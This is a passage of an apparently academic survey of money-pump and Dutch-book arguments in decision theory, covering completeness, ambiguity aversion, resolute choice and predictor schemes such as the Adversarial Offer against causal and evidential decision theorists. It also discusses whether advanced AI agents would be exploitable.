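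He gets a little safety for his penny each time, so he has no guaranteed loss. Bales calls this "quasi-exploitability" and doubts that advanced AI would avoid it. An AI that cared about suffering in proportion to the number of sufferers might assign infinite disvalue to the suffering of infinitely many people, and would then give up a fixed amount to avoid any chance of it. A swindler could not necessarily exploit this AI easily. If he promised infinite value for £100, the AI would have to consider that he might be lying and that it might have a better use for the £100. Bales concludes that exploitation gives us no good argument for continuity. There are formal models of agents that do without continuity.

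### The dispute over completeness

An agent has a gap between two options, and so has incomplete preferences, if it neither prefers one nor is indifferent between them. We can tell a gap from indifference by improving one option slightly. Elliott Thornley (2023), writing as EJT in *There are no coherence theorems*, gives the example of choosing between a Fabergé egg and a long-lost wedding album. If you were indifferent, adding a dollar to the egg would make you prefer it, but if you have a gap, you might still prefer neither.

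These preferences allow a money pump, but they don't force you to make the trades, so a dealer can't count on it. You could swap the egg for the album, then the album for the egg less a dollar. Neither trade goes against your preferences, yet you would have lost a dollar.

Gustafsson therefore builds a pump that is meant to force the loss. You have the egg, and the dealer announces four offers, any of which ends the matter if you accept:

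1. Keep the egg and pay $1.
2. Keep the egg and pay $2.
3. Swap the egg for the album.
4. Swap the egg for the album and pay $1.

At the fourth offer, you might choose either the egg or the album less $1, because you have a gap between them. Declining the third offer could therefore leave you with the album less $1, and couldn't get you anything you prefer to the album. Gustafsson argues that you should be cautious and accept the album. The second offer is then a choice between the egg less $2 and the album, and again you might choose either. So declining the first offer could leave you with the egg less $2, and couldn't get you anything you prefer to the egg less $1. You pay the dollar immediately, although you could have kept the egg for free.

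Thornley answers with a policy of never choosing something worse than an option you have already turned down. If you decline the album at the third offer, you won't accept the album less $1 at the fourth. You can then refuse every offer and keep the egg. Thornley argues that this policy protects an agent from every pump for completeness. It also never requires the agent to act against a preference, provided that the agent's strict preferences are transitive, it knows what offers are coming, and it can look ahead. According to *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024), Petersen has since formalized the reply as a rule of choice, and many decision theorists already accept that rational preferences can be incomplete.

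Gustafsson objects that by the fourth offer, the agent can no longer have the album for free, so that lost chance shouldn't affect its choice. He sees nothing irrational in choosing the album less $1 at that point, because he assumes that only the options still ahead of an agent bear on what it should choose. He may be right about what rationality requires, but an agent that follows Thornley's policy still keeps its egg and its money. Since we are asking what a capable agent could be like, I think Thornley's argument is stronger here.

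Bales is more favourable to the money pump, which he suspects succeeds for his purpose of modelling how an advanced AI would behave. Thornley asks whether the AI would really decide by maximising expected utility. The difference matters because the preferences of an agent who follows Thornley's policy can look complete to an observer. Someone who watched you give up the egg for the album, then refuse the egg less a dollar, might conclude that you had preferred the album all along.

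Thornley also points out that Gustafsson's arguments for the other three axioms assume completeness, so they fail if completeness does. That is true of the arguments for the full axioms, but some weaker results hold without it. Gustafsson's pump for circular preferences does not assume completeness, and neither does his pump for the person who wants to avoid being offered a guaranteed $1 million.

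Incomplete preferences also raise a different kind of problem. *Incompleteness, Independence, and Negative Dominance* (2023) proves that, if an agent's preferences have gaps over a rich enough range of options, independence conflicts with the plausible principle that an agent who prefers one lottery to another must prefer some possible outcome of the first to some possible outcome of the second. Such an agent has to give up one of the two principles, which affects how its preferences fit together but doesn't by itself cost it any money.

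### Keeping to a plan

The coffee drinker could also escape by planning to refuse every offer and then keeping to the plan. Philosophers call this resolute choice. Gustafsson distinguishes six versions of it and argues that none of them successfully defends the preferences that money pumps exploit.

In the most direct version, the drinker refuses C at the last offer even though she prefers it to A, all things considered. Gustafsson thinks it is irrational to choose against your own preference. The plan might instead change her preferences so that she no longer wants C. But then she avoids the pump by giving up her circular preferences, which is consistent with the argument's conclusion that she should give them up. Or the plan might make her unable to accept later offers, as ropes kept Odysseus from steering towards the Sirens. Gustafsson replies that tying yourself down is an extra option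 that isn't in the original problem, and that if we include it, we can make it too expensive to be worth taking.

A more promising idea is that she cares about keeping to her plans, either as a second-order preference or as part of what she wants from the outcome. She prefers C to A, but she would rather keep her plan and get A than break it and get C. Gustafsson answers that it is irrational to care about a past plan, or about whether someone has pumped you, for its own sake. In the sixth version, she keeps to a plan only when she doesn't prefer to depart from it. This doesn't help her, since she does prefer C, but it does help agents with gaps in their preferences. Thornley's policy works in a similar way.

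These answers are less effective at ruling out a powerful agent. A machine that always carried out its original plan might be irrational by Gustafsson's standards, but it would not lose its money. The orthogonality thesis for goals also makes it hard to rule out an agent that cares about its plans. If an intelligent agent can care only about counting grains of sand, it can presumably care about keeping to a plan.

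Bales raises a related problem. With enough freedom in describing what an agent wants, we can interpret any behaviour as maximising expected utility. Suppose someone pays a penny to swap an apple for a banana, another to swap the banana for a carrot, and a third to get the apple back. This could be a money pump, or she may have wanted a banana at one o'clock, a carrot at two and an apple at three, and paid to get them. Gustafsson blocks this kind of reinterpretation by treating two outcomes as the same whenever rationality requires indifference between them. But someone predicting an AI's behaviour can't assume that the AI respects that requirement, so they must first learn something about its goals.

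### Aversion to ambiguity

In January 2026, the philosophers Elga and Gustafsson extended the money-pump method to people who dislike betting when they don't know the odds, in *Money pumps for agents who are ambiguity-averse or ambiguity-seeking*. Suppose one urn contains equal numbers of red and black balls, and a second contains red and black balls in unknown proportions. Someone will draw a ball from each. Many people would rather have a $100 ticket on red from the first urn than on red from the second, and they also prefer the first urn when betting on black. No single probability for red in the second urn fits both preferences, because if the probability of red is below one half, the probability of black is above it.

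Elga and Gustafsson first show that these preferences will reverse. Imagine that you are going to learn whether the two balls match in colour. If they match, the two red tickets pay in exactly the same circumstances, so you will be indifferent between them. If they don't match, there are two possibilities:

- You will like red from the unknown urn at least as much as red from the known urn. Then, whatever you learn, you will no longer prefer the known urn for red.
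- You will still prefer red from the known urn. But when the colours differ, black from the unknown urn pays exactly when red from the known urn does. So you will now prefer black from the unknown urn to black from the known urn, and whatever you learn, you will no longer prefer the known urn for black.

Either way, there is a ticket from the known urn that you prefer now and know you will stop preferring. A dealer can exploit this by giving you that ticket with a one-cent charge attached, so that you will be willing to swap it for the other ticket once you learn whether the balls match. He then asks for one more cent in return for not offering the swap. You know that otherwise you will end up with the ticket you now like less, so you pay, although you could have kept what you had by refusing every offer.

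The usual arguments from looking ahead assume that rational agents expect to choose rationally even after making an irrational choice. Elga and Gustafsson drop that assumption, as Gustafsson and Rabinowicz did for circular preferences. They also assume no particular theory of how ambiguity-averse people form beliefs or make decisions. But they assume that the agent's preferences are complete and transitive, and remain so as it learns. For agents whose preferences have gaps because of ambiguity, Elga and Gustafsson cite Gustafsson's arguments for completeness, including a forthcoming one based on behaviour. An ambiguity-averse agent could therefore still try to escape the money pump by having incomplete preferences and following Thornley's policy, or by keeping to a plan.

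### Whether advanced AI would avoid exploitation

To predict how capable agents will behave from what is irrational, we need a premise about what those agents are like. Bales examines the premise that artificial general intelligence (AGI), by which he means AI at least roughly as cognitively capable as humans, will not be exploitable. The argument for it is that developers will work hard to make such systems competent, competition will eliminate the weaker ones, and AI will help to improve its successors. Since being exploitable makes an agent less competent, these efforts should make AGI unexploitable.

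Bales doubts that competition will completely remove vulnerability to money pumps. Companies face fierce competition, yet many boards decide by majority vote, which can produce circular preferences. Suppose Alice and Bob prefer X to Y, Bob and Carol prefer Y to Z, and Carol and Alice prefer Z to X. Each member's preferences can be consistent even though the board prefers X to Y, Y to Z, and Z to X. Boards presumably keep voting this way because the weakness rarely does them much harm or because voting has other advantages. Greater intelligence doesn't clearly bring greater consistency either. Many animals come closer than humans to satisfying the axioms, perhaps because an agent with a more detailed picture of the world has more preferences to keep consistent.

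To money-pump a superintelligence, someone would need to know its preferences, want to exploit them, and have something to trade. If its cyclic preferences involved a rare mineral, that person would need a supply of it. Few humans would be in a position to try, and the superintelligence might notice what they were doing. Another AI would be a more serious threat, especially if it could read the superintelligence's source code. Circumstances can also lead an agent through a bad series of choices without anyone exploiting it, but that gives the agent reason to fix only the weaknesses that are likely to come up.

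Satisfying the axioms wouldn't protect an AI from everyday exploitation. Fraudsters lie, employers use their economic power, and investors profit from knowing more than the people they trade with. An AI might gain more from learning about finance than from making its preferences consistent. Perfect consistency may also require more computation than any agent has available. And an AI with circular preferences might not want its successor to be free of them. If it prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A, a successor that instead preferred A to C would be willing to pay to replace C with A, which the original AI would consider a change for the worse.

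Developers might even want some violations. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) criticises the usual method of collecting data on human preferences, which forces people to choose between options even when they find them incomparable. It recommends giving up completeness, and a developer who followed this advice would aim for an AI with gaps in its preferences.

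Bales concludes that competition and development will tend to make AI harder to exploit, particularly in common situations and where the risk of exploitation is serious. This makes a powerful agent with easily discovered preference cycles unlikely in a world full of clever traders. But such an agent could easily have inconsistencies that are hard to find or that those around it can't exploit.

### Why the pumps do not decide between CDT and EDT

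Money pumps constrain how an agent ranks prospects, but CDT and EDT disagree about which prospect an act offers. Given the same beliefs about Newcomb's problem, an EDT agent thinks taking only the opaque box offers a much better chance of $1,000,000 than a CDT agent does. Both agents prefer a better chance of a million to a worse one, and both can have preferences over prospects that satisfy all four axioms, which leaves the dealer no cycle or reversal to exploit.

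Bales therefore sets aside the debate between CDT and EDT as "largely independent" of his subject. He mentions Garrabrant's suggestion that the whole argument for expected utility fails under one rival to both theories. Updateless agents can at least avoid some pumps, because they follow the policy that looked best at the start. In the two-stage gamble for $3 million, an updateless agent could decide in advance to refuse the certain $1 million, and would then have no reason to pay the dealer to withhold it. CDT agents are vulnerable to a different scheme, a Dutch book in which the seller predicts what they will buy.

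## How a predictor can take money from a causal decision theorist

Newcomb's problem leaves a CDT agent poorer than an EDT agent, but nobody profits at her expense. She still receives $1,000, and because she expects the opaque box to be empty, she would not pay more than that to play. *Extracting Money from Causal Decision Theorists* (Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2021) presents a related problem in which a seller profits from a buyer who follows the standard form of CDT, even though the buyer is free to refuse.

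### The Adversarial Offer

A seller has two boxes, B1 and B2, priced at $1 each. The buyer may buy one of them or neither. Yesterday the seller predicted what he would do, and she put $3 in each box that she thought he would not buy. If she expected him to buy B1, only B2 contains money, and if she expected him to buy nothing, both do. She is right 75% of the time, and the buyer knows all of this. She can foresee the result of any coin flip or other source of randomness available to him.

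Any box he buys contains $3 only if she predicted wrongly, so on average it is worth 0.25 × $3 = $0.75 and he loses $0.25. EDT and FDT buyers see this and buy nothing.

A CDT buyer reasons that he cannot change what is in the boxes, so he uses the probabilities he has before taking his own choice into account. Let p1, p2 and p0 be his probabilities that the seller predicted he would buy B1, B2 and nothing. B1 contains money if she predicted B2 or nothing, and B2 contains money if she predicted B1 or nothing, so:

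P(money in B1) + P(money in B2) = (p0 + p2) + (p0 + p1) = 1 + p0

The two probabilities add up to at least 1, so at least one of them is one half or more. He values the corresponding box at $1.50 or more, at least $0.50 above its price, so he buys it. Once he has paid, he treats his purchase as evidence about the prediction and agrees with the seller that the box is worth only $0.75. He can foresee this regret, but he does not include it in his calculation.

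He does not learn to stop by losing money, because the sum is at least 1 whatever he believes about the prediction. Casper describes a similar game against a predictor who has the agent's source code, in which a CDT agent loses every round and keeps playing.

The seller does not need to be right as often as 75% of the time. She knows that a CDT buyer will take one of the boxes, so she would be right half the time by guessing. Suppose she does slightly better, with accuracy 1/2 + ε, and puts x dollars in the box she expects him to leave. He values one of the boxes at x/2 or more, so he buys if x is above $2. The box he buys contains the money with probability 1/2 − ε, so it is worth less than $1 as long as

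x < 2 / (1 − 2ε)

Some amount fits between these two limits whenever ε is above zero. At 51% accuracy, the upper limit is about $2.04. If the seller puts in $2.02, the buyer expects to gain at least a cent but loses about a cent on average. Many people are predictable enough for this. Oesterheld and Conitzer mention an online rock-paper-scissors program that had reportedly played about 2.2 million rounds by October 2020 and won 61% more often than it lost.

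### Paying to avoid the offer

A buyer who loses $0.25 on average still wins sometimes. To make the loss certain, Oesterheld and Conitzer add an earlier step. The seller makes her prediction on Sunday and will offer the boxes on Tuesday. On Monday, she tells the buyer that if he pays her $0.20, she will not offer them. He cannot commit on Monday to what he will do on Tuesday.

He would lose nothing by refusing both offers. But on Monday a CDT buyer knows that he will buy a box on Tuesday, even if he does not yet know which one. He forecasts that purchase as an outsider would and expects to lose $0.25, so he pays the $0.20, which is a sure loss. An EDT agent who knew that he would switch to CDT by Tuesday would also pay, so the problem is how the buyer will choose on Tuesday.

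The seller does not have to know more than the buyer, because someone else could make the prediction and fill the boxes without the seller ever looking inside.

Spencer (2021) gives a parallel case in *An argument against causal decision theory*. An agent can enter one room and receive $35, or enter another and take either an envelope containing $40 or one of two closed boxes. A reliable predictor has put $100 in one box if he expected her to take the other, or $50 in each if he expected her to take the envelope. Since the boxes contain $100 in total, a CDT agent values at least one of them at $50 or more, so she never takes the envelope. She foresees that she would probably end up with an empty box, so she settles for the $35 when she could have had $40 for certain. Spencer does not blame her for avoiding the second room, given how she would choose there, but he thinks it is a mistake to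 be the kind of agent who would pass over the envelope.

A defender of CDT can reply that an agent's view of a choice may reasonably change over time. A CDT agent facing Newcomb's problem will pay for a contract that commits her to taking one box, but only if she can sign it before the prediction is made. Oesterheld and Conitzer answer that here the prediction has already been made by Monday, and the buyer learns nothing new before Tuesday. On Monday he treats his Tuesday purchase as evidence about the boxes, but he stops doing so when Tuesday comes.

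### Whether a CDT agent can be unpredictable

The seller can profit from any advantage over guessing, so a CDT agent would have to be completely unpredictable to be safe from her. A deterministic program cannot be unpredictable to a seller who has its source code, because she can run it and see what it does. One could insist that such a program is not really following CDT, but that would be an odd defence here, since it implies that a large class of machines cannot follow CDT, however intelligent they are.

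Neal (2026), in *When to Take One Box, When to Take Two*, develops a more careful version of the defence. The paper considers a variant of Newcomb's problem in which the agent also bets on whether the predictor was right, and in which a CDT agent who leans towards one choice starts to prefer another. If a screen showed her current choice, a button changed it, and a timer made it final at a moment she could not know exactly, she would keep finding reasons to press the button. The result would depend on exactly when she pressed it, which a stray thought could alter, so her choice would be effectively random. Neal argues that nobody could predict the result without simulating her thoughts in detail, and that forbidding her to randomise amounts to forbidding her to use CDT. Neal suggests that the same might be true of the Adversarial Offer, but does not show that it is.

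This is more convincing for people than for programs. In a problem called Death in Damascus, Yudkowsky and Soares describe a CDT agent caught in a similar loop. Death has predicted whether the agent will be in Damascus or Aleppo tomorrow and will be waiting there. When the agent decides on Aleppo, he concludes that Death will be there and prefers Damascus, which makes him expect Death in Damascus. He could stop after a fixed number of rounds and go to the city he prefers at that point. But anyone who knew his starting beliefs and the number of rounds could work out where he would go.

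Another defence is that an accurate predictor may have to simulate the agent, in which case the agent cannot rule out being the simulation. In *Can CDT rationalise the ex ante optimal policy via modified anthropics?*, Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2024) apply this idea to Newcomb's problem. If a CDT agent thinks there is a 50% chance that she is the simulation, taking one box is worth $499,500 more to her than taking both, because choosing one box in the simulation causes the predictor to fill it. They prove that suitable beliefs of this kind make CDT compatible with the policy that looks best in advance, across a wide class of problems. But their version of CDT works poorly when the agent cannot randomise.

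The difficulty in the Adversarial Offer is that a buyer who expects to decline has a reason to buy. If he is real, both boxes are probably full, so he should buy one. If he is simulated, his choice doesn't affect his earnings, since the real buyer will decline anyway.

Suppose the buyer has a coin that the seller cannot predict. If he let it pick the box, he would find $3 half the time and gain $0.50 on average. An EDT agent would want to toss the coin. *Evidential Decision Theory via Partial Markov Categories* (2023) works through a version of Death in Damascus in which the EDT agent does so. A CDT buyer, however, values the toss at the average of what he thinks the two boxes are worth, which is never more than the value of the better box. He is willing to toss the coin only when he values the boxes equally, and even then he could just as well follow a rule such as "in a tie, take B1".

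Oesterheld and Conitzer also describe a seller who can see whether the buyer tosses a coin and who empties both boxes if he does. Tossing the coin would then cause a loss, so a CDT buyer picks a box without tossing and loses money as before. The scheme is less reliable if the seller can only predict the toss and leaves the boxes empty whenever she expects one, because a buyer who suspects that she expects a toss will keep his dollar.

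### Ratifiable options and staying undecided

Some causal decision theorists require an option to be ratifiable, meaning that it still looks best to a CDT agent once she knows she will choose it. Taking both boxes in Newcomb's problem is ratifiable. In the Adversarial Offer without a coin, no option is. If the buyer knows that he will buy one box, the other looks better, and if he knows that he will buy neither, both look like bargains. If he has a coin that the seller can't predict, taking each box half the time is ratifiable and makes him money. But the seller can remove this option too, by filling neither box when she predicts that he will randomise.

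In *More troublesome sequential choices*, the philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz argues that Oesterheld and Conitzer have picked the wrong form of CDT. Their buyer evaluates his options using the beliefs he had before deliberating. Schwarz requires the chosen option to have the highest expected utility at the moment of choice. Buying B1, buying B2 and declining all fail this requirement, so the buyer should remain undecided. If the seller cannot foresee how this indecision will end, the buyer makes a profit on average and has no reason to pay $0.20 on Monday. He then does better than an EDT buyer, who only breaks even.

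Even indecision is unstable if the seller can foresee how the buyer's indecision will end. Schwarz finds it intuitive that declining is still better than buying, which would remove the problem. But he can also understand the view that rationality neither permits nor forbids any of the options in such a case. On that view, it seems acceptable to him to pay $0.20 on Monday if you expect to buy a box on Tuesday. That may be a reasonable view of rationality, but a machine still has to do something, and a seller who knows what it will do can take its money whether or not any norm applies.

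### Whole policies and several probabilities

Oesterheld and Conitzer note that a CDT agent avoids the sure loss if he chooses a whole policy on Monday and keeps to it. He would not pay the $0.20, because paying it is worse than refusing both offers. But the prediction is already fixed on Monday, so the policy that looks best to him then is to buy one of the boxes on Tuesday. He therefore loses $0.25 on average instead of $0.20 for certain. Similarly, Spencer calculates that an agent who could choose a whole sequence of acts would enter the second room, but to take one of the boxes, not the $40.

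The agent is safer if he follows the policy he would have chosen before Sunday, when his policy could still influence the prediction. That policy would have been to buy nothing. As with money pumps, keeping to a plan protects him whether or not doing so is rational.

Oesterheld and Conitzer object that it is unclear which earlier moment should count. Suppose an agent decides on Thursday whether to eat a peppermint, a predictor scans her brain on Friday, and she faces Newcomb's problem on Saturday. If she follows the policy she would have chosen before her first decision, she takes one box, because that decision came before the scan. A causal decision theorist may find it hard to accept that her choice on Saturday depends on whether she had to decide about a peppermint on Thursday. An updateless agent could avoid the problem by always using a very early viewpoint, but she would then take one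 box in most versions of Newcomb's problem, which is what causal decision theorists set out to avoid.

The buyer could also use several probability distributions instead of one, and judge each option by the distribution that is worst for it. B1 is probably empty on one distribution, and B2 is probably empty on another. If each box has a 25% chance of being full on its worst distribution, he values each at $0.75 and buys neither. He still takes both boxes in Newcomb's problem, because that gains him $1,000 on every distribution. If he has an unpredictable coin, he will want to use it to choose a box, since the average value of the two boxes is at least $1.50 on every distribution. Oesterheld and Conitzer consider this a real solution. But judging options by their worst cases is a form of ambiguity aversion, so the buyer may be vulnerable to Elga and Gustafsson's money pump.

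### A cycle of three boxes

*Escaping the cycle* (Gallow 2022) presents a scheme that works against many more versions of CDT, including Gallow's own. Three boxes, A, B and C, stand in a circle. A predictor has put nothing in the box she expects the agent to end up with, $100 in the next box around the circle, and a bill for $100 in the one after that. She is right 80% of the time and makes each of the two possible mistakes 10% of the time. The agent picks a box and can then pay $60 to swap it for the next one.

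Suppose the agent picks A, so that she must now keep A or pay for B. There is a 10% chance that the predictor wrongly expected C, in which case B is worth $200 less than A. If the predictor expected either A or B, then B is worth $100 more than A. On average, B is better by

0.9 × $100 − 0.1 × $200 = $70

This is true whatever the agent believes about which of the two she will choose, so she pays the $60. But the box she gets is usually empty, and its possible gains and bills cancel out, so she loses $60 on average. She could have had B for free by picking it first. An EDT agent keeps her original box and breaks even.

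Refusing to settle does not help here, because swapping still looks better to the agent when she is certain that she will swap, which makes it the ratifiable option. Gallow's argument needs only Minimal CDT, the principle that you should take one of two options if it has the higher causal expected utility whichever you choose. Orthodox causal decision theorists accept this principle, and so do many who have revised the theory to deal with unstable choices.

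An agent who uses several probability distributions and judges each option by its worst case also pays to swap, because by Gallow's formulas keeping A is worth −$70 at worst and swapping −$60. An agent who chose a whole plan and kept to it would avoid this, because picking A and then paying to swap to B is always $60 worse than picking B at the start.

Schwarz finds this case harder than the Adversarial Offer. An agent might sensibly pay $0.20 to protect herself from a foolish purchase, but here the three boxes are equally good when she first picks one, so it is odd that she then pays to change. He adds that the predictor must be able to predict her first pick. If it were unpredictable, she would do best not to swap.

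Gallow accepts the loss and compares it to a tragedy of the commons, in which people who each act rationally bring about a bad result for all. An agent who cannot bind her later self is like a group that cannot coordinate. Schwarz replies that such tragedies cannot arise among people who all care only about the total good, and the agent's earlier and later selves both care only about her total winnings. In his view, the case is closer to Newcomb's problem, because the predictor leaves a CDT agent with worse boxes. The predictor leaves A empty if she expects an EDT agent to pick it first, but if she expects a CDT agent to pick A first, she foresees the swap and puts the bill in A. Gallow says this defence is unavailable because an agent who refused to swap would make more money from the same boxes.

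Spencer agrees with Gallow that a series of rational choices can lead to a sure loss, so he does not think exploitability alone refutes CDT. But he does not think this excuses the agent who takes $35. If the agent considers the two boxes in the second room equally promising, every plan that involves entering that room looks better than $35 both before and after she enters.

### Bets before and after the choice

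Abram Demski's *Dutch-Booking CDT* describes a dealer who exploits the change in a CDT agent's expectations once she has acted, without needing to predict anything. In Death in Damascus, suppose that she is equally likely to choose either city and, while choosing, gives herself a 50% chance of surviving. The dealer offers her a bet that takes 1 unit of utility from her and gives her 3 if she survives. She values it at 0.5 × 3 − 1 = 0.5 and accepts.

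Once she has chosen a city, she takes her choice as evidence of where Death is and expects to die. The dealer then offers her half a unit in exchange for a promise to pay him 3 units if she survives. She accepts this too. The payments of 3 cancel out, and she has lost half a unit whether she lives or dies. She may have foreseen the second deal, but the dealer will offer it whether or not she takes the first, and she cannot stop herself from accepting it.

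Demski's argument requires the agent to give a nonzero probability to an act that the causal and evidential calculations value differently, and the amount she can lose shrinks with that probability. This protects some CDT agents. In Newcomb's problem, if an agent is certain that she will take both boxes, the two calculations give that act the same value. They differ only on the value of taking one box, which she is certain not to do, so the dealer cannot exploit the difference. Demski intends the argument to apply to any theory whose hypothetical expectations differ from conditional expectations, which could include FDT.

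### Which CDT agents lose, and to whom

The outcomes depend on how the agent applies CDT and on what the predictor can foresee. Amounts in the table are averages.

| How the agent applies CDT | Adversarial Offer, no unpredictable coin | Adversarial Offer, with an unpredictable coin | Gallow's cycle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uses its beliefs from before deliberating | Loses $0.25 | May ignore the coin and lose $0.25 | Pays $60 |
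| Takes only ratifiable options | Has no permitted option | Gains $0.50 | Pays $60 |
| Must maximise at the moment of choice (Schwarz) | Has no stable choice | Gains $0.50 | Pays $60 |
| Follows the best policy as seen after the prediction | Loses $0.25 | May ignore the coin and lose $0.25 | Does not pay |
| Follows the best policy as seen before the prediction | Breaks even | Gains $0.50 | Does not pay |
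| Judges by the worst of several distributions | Breaks even | Gains $0.50 | Pays $60 |

Only an agent that follows the policy that looked best before the prediction avoids a loss in every column, and it does so by giving up two-boxing in most versions of Newcomb's problem. Agents that keep to the usual causal verdict there can lose money to someone who predicts them well enough. (EDT agents can lose money too, in other problems.)

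These losses could become large, since the seller could charge $1 million for each box instead of $1. As with money pumps, the main threat to a superintelligence would be another AI that could read its code, although a source of randomness outside the code might protect it. A CDT agent can also foresee the danger and will pay to avoid such sellers, as the buyer does on Monday. A powerful CDT agent could therefore do well among parties that cannot read its code. If its rivals can read it, the agent would have to keep paying to avoid them or change how it chooses.

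## Losses by the rivals of causal decision theory, and why no theory wins everywhere

An EDT agent would refuse the Adversarial Offer, but other schemes can take its money, and FDT agents also do worse than other agents in some problems. If every theory loses somewhere, we can infer little from a loss in one invented case about whether a highly intelligent agent could follow the theory, so we need to know which losses matter.

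### Blackmail that works on an EDT agent

Soares and Fallenstein (2014), in *Toward Idealized Decision Theory*, imagine an AI that has grown rich on the stock market. It thinks there is a 0.4% chance of a scandal at a company it has invested in, which would cost it $150 million. A researcher known for honesty has the AI's source code and can predict its reactions perfectly. The researcher finds out whether there is a scandal, and then sends the AI a demand for $100 million in just two cases:

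- There is no scandal, and the AI will pay.
- There is a scandal, and the AI will refuse.

The message explains this procedure without revealing which case applies. An EDT agent that receives it reasons that if it pays, there is no scandal and it loses only $100 million, whereas if it refuses, there is a scandal and it loses $150 million. Paying is better news, so it pays. But paying does not prevent a scandal, and it leaves the AI $100 million poorer whether or not there is one.

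We can see how bad the policy is by comparing average losses before any message arrives. An AI that would pay gets the message whenever there is no scandal, and an AI that would refuse gets it only when there is one:

Paying: 0.996 × $100 million + 0.004 × $150 million = $100.2 million

Refusing: 0.004 × $150 million = $0.6 million

An AI that refuses to pay rarely gets the message, though it is always bad news when it comes. An AI that pays spends money to get good news that was almost certainly true anyway.

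A CDT agent refuses because its choice cannot affect the scandal. An updateless EDT agent would also refuse, since it would compare the two policies in advance and prefer the one that loses $0.6 million. Yudkowsky and Soares tell a similar story about a homeowner and termites, and argue that the usual refinements of EDT don't help. The homeowner pays even if she understands her own inclinations perfectly and already knows that she will pay. She is safe only if she is certain that she will refuse, because then she cannot evaluate paying.

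This blackmailer needs to be much more accurate than the seller in the Adversarial Offer, who only has to do slightly better than guessing. Because the scandal is so unlikely, even a few wrong predictions would make the message weak evidence that it had happened. If the researcher errs equally often about agents who pay and agents who refuse, an EDT agent pays only when the predictions are right at least about 99.8% of the time. Someone who could run the AI's code might be that accurate.

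EDT agents can also lose money without a blackmailer. In another of Yudkowsky and Soares's examples, an agent can take $1 or $100. A cosmic ray has a tiny chance of making her do the opposite of what she would otherwise have done, in which case she will need a $1,000 hospital check-up. If she believes she almost always takes the $1, taking the $100 would be evidence that a cosmic ray has hit her. She therefore takes the $1, which makes her belief correct.

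### A game in which EDT agents end up poorer

Supporters of EDT often argue that their theory must be better because its followers predictably end up richer in Newcomb's problem. Philosophers call this the "Why ain'cha rich?" argument. Weatherson (2024), in *Why Ain't Evidentialists Rich?*, replies with a game in which the same argument favours a causal theory.

A fair coin lands, and only the player sees it. She then signals Up or Down to a demon, who tries to guess how the coin landed. Before the game, the demon predicted what she would signal after heads and after tails, and his predictions are almost never wrong. If he expected the same signal either way, or if her signal surprises him, he guesses at random. The player's payoffs are as follows.

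| Coin | Signal | Demon guesses heads | Demon guesses tails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heads | Up | 40 | 400 |
| Heads | Down | 0 | 0 |
| Tails | Up | 40 | 28 |
| Tails | Down | 0 | 44 |

After heads, everyone signals Up. After tails, the result depends on what the demon expected:

- If he expected Up, he guesses at random whatever she does. Up is then worth (40 + 28)/2 = 34 on average, and Down is worth (0 + 44)/2 = 22.
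- If he expected Down, he takes Up as a sign of heads, so Up is worth 40. He takes Down as a sign of tails, so Down is worth 44.

An EDT agent assumes that the demon has predicted her correctly, so she compares 34 for Up with 44 for Down and signals Down. Her signals then always reveal how the coin landed. She gets 40 after heads and 44 after tails, an average of 42.

Weatherson compares her with an agent who follows the version of CDT that Gallow defends. That agent considers both possible predictions and compares 34 + 40 = 74 for Up with 22 + 44 = 66 for Down, so she always signals Up. The demon therefore learns nothing from her signal and guesses at random. Her average is (40 + 400 + 40 + 28)/4 = 127.

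Other causal decision theorists would choose differently. Some follow EDT in a case like this and would also average 42, some permit either signal, and some say the answer depends on how likely the agent initially thinks she is to choose each signal. So the game does not show that CDT agents in general do better.

It doesn't show that Gallow's version is better either. If we replace the payoff of 400 with x, the EDT agent still averages 42, because the demon never guesses wrongly when she plays. The other agent averages (108 + x)/4, which is less than 42 if x is below 60. So the ranking depends on x, which is available only after heads, although the two agents choose differently only after tails. Neither considers x when making that choice. An updateless agent would, because she would compare whole policies before the coin landed. Weatherson concludes that supporters of EDT cannot consistently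 rely on the argument from riches, but leaves open whether supporters of theories like FDT can.

Wells had already proposed a two-step case against EDT in *Equal Opportunity and Newcomb's Problem*. A fair coin determines whether a box contains a $6,000 check or a $4,000 invoice. The agent must take the box, either for free or for $3,000. A predictor has forecast whether she will pay for the box, and has set a light based partly on this forecast and partly on the box's contents. She can look at the light for free or pay $2,000 not to see it.

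If an EDT agent looks at the light, she will pay for the box whether the light is on or off, because in each case paying is evidence that the box holds the check. Before looking, she considers that payment a waste of $3,000, so she pays $2,000 not to look, takes the box for free, and loses $1,000 on average. A CDT agent looks at the light, takes the box for free either way, and gains $1,000 on average.

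Arif Ahmed, a prominent defender of EDT, denies in *Equal Opportunities in Newcomb's Problem and Elsewhere* that Wells has described a decision problem in which this claim is true. He distinguishes four problems Wells might have in mind and argues that EDT agents do at least as well as CDT agents in all of them. As Weatherson summarises the reply, the two agents expect to act differently at the second step, so they are not in equivalent situations at the first. Weatherson answers that the same is true in Newcomb's problem, where a CDT agent expects the opaque box to be empty and an EDT agent expects it to be full. If that difference makes a comparison unfair, EDT's supporters lose their best-known example. Weatherson's own game avoids this objection, because agents who see tails have the same beliefs about what they would have done after heads.

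### When two agents face the same problem

Comparing agents' winnings is informative only if the agents had the same chances. Wells imagines a version of Newcomb's problem in which someone puts the million in the box for people with blue eyes. Blue-eyed people who take one box get rich, but only because of their eyes, and each leaves $1,000 behind. Wells thinks one-boxers in the original problem are similar, since the predictor rewards some feature of their brains. But people cannot change their eye colour by deciding differently, whereas the predictor looks for whatever will lead to one choice or the other.

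Causal decision theorists often say that two-boxers who leave with $1,000 never had an opportunity to get more. Ahmed (2019), in *Frankfurt cases and the Newcomb Problem*, argues that no one can consistently use this defence while holding the common view that the agent in a Frankfurt case, a type of thought experiment about free will, has no opportunity to act otherwise.

Schwarz argues in *Why ain'cha rich?* that all such comparisons assume what they are meant to prove. Ahmed counts two agents as facing the same choice if they have the same information, and on that basis one-boxers do better. Schwarz requires everything outside the agents' control to be the same, including what is in the box, so two-boxers do better by $1,000. Supporters of FDT group situations more broadly than either, so two agents who see different amounts of money may count as facing the same choice. Schwarz admits that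 he has no neutral argument for his own method, and doubts that the others have one.

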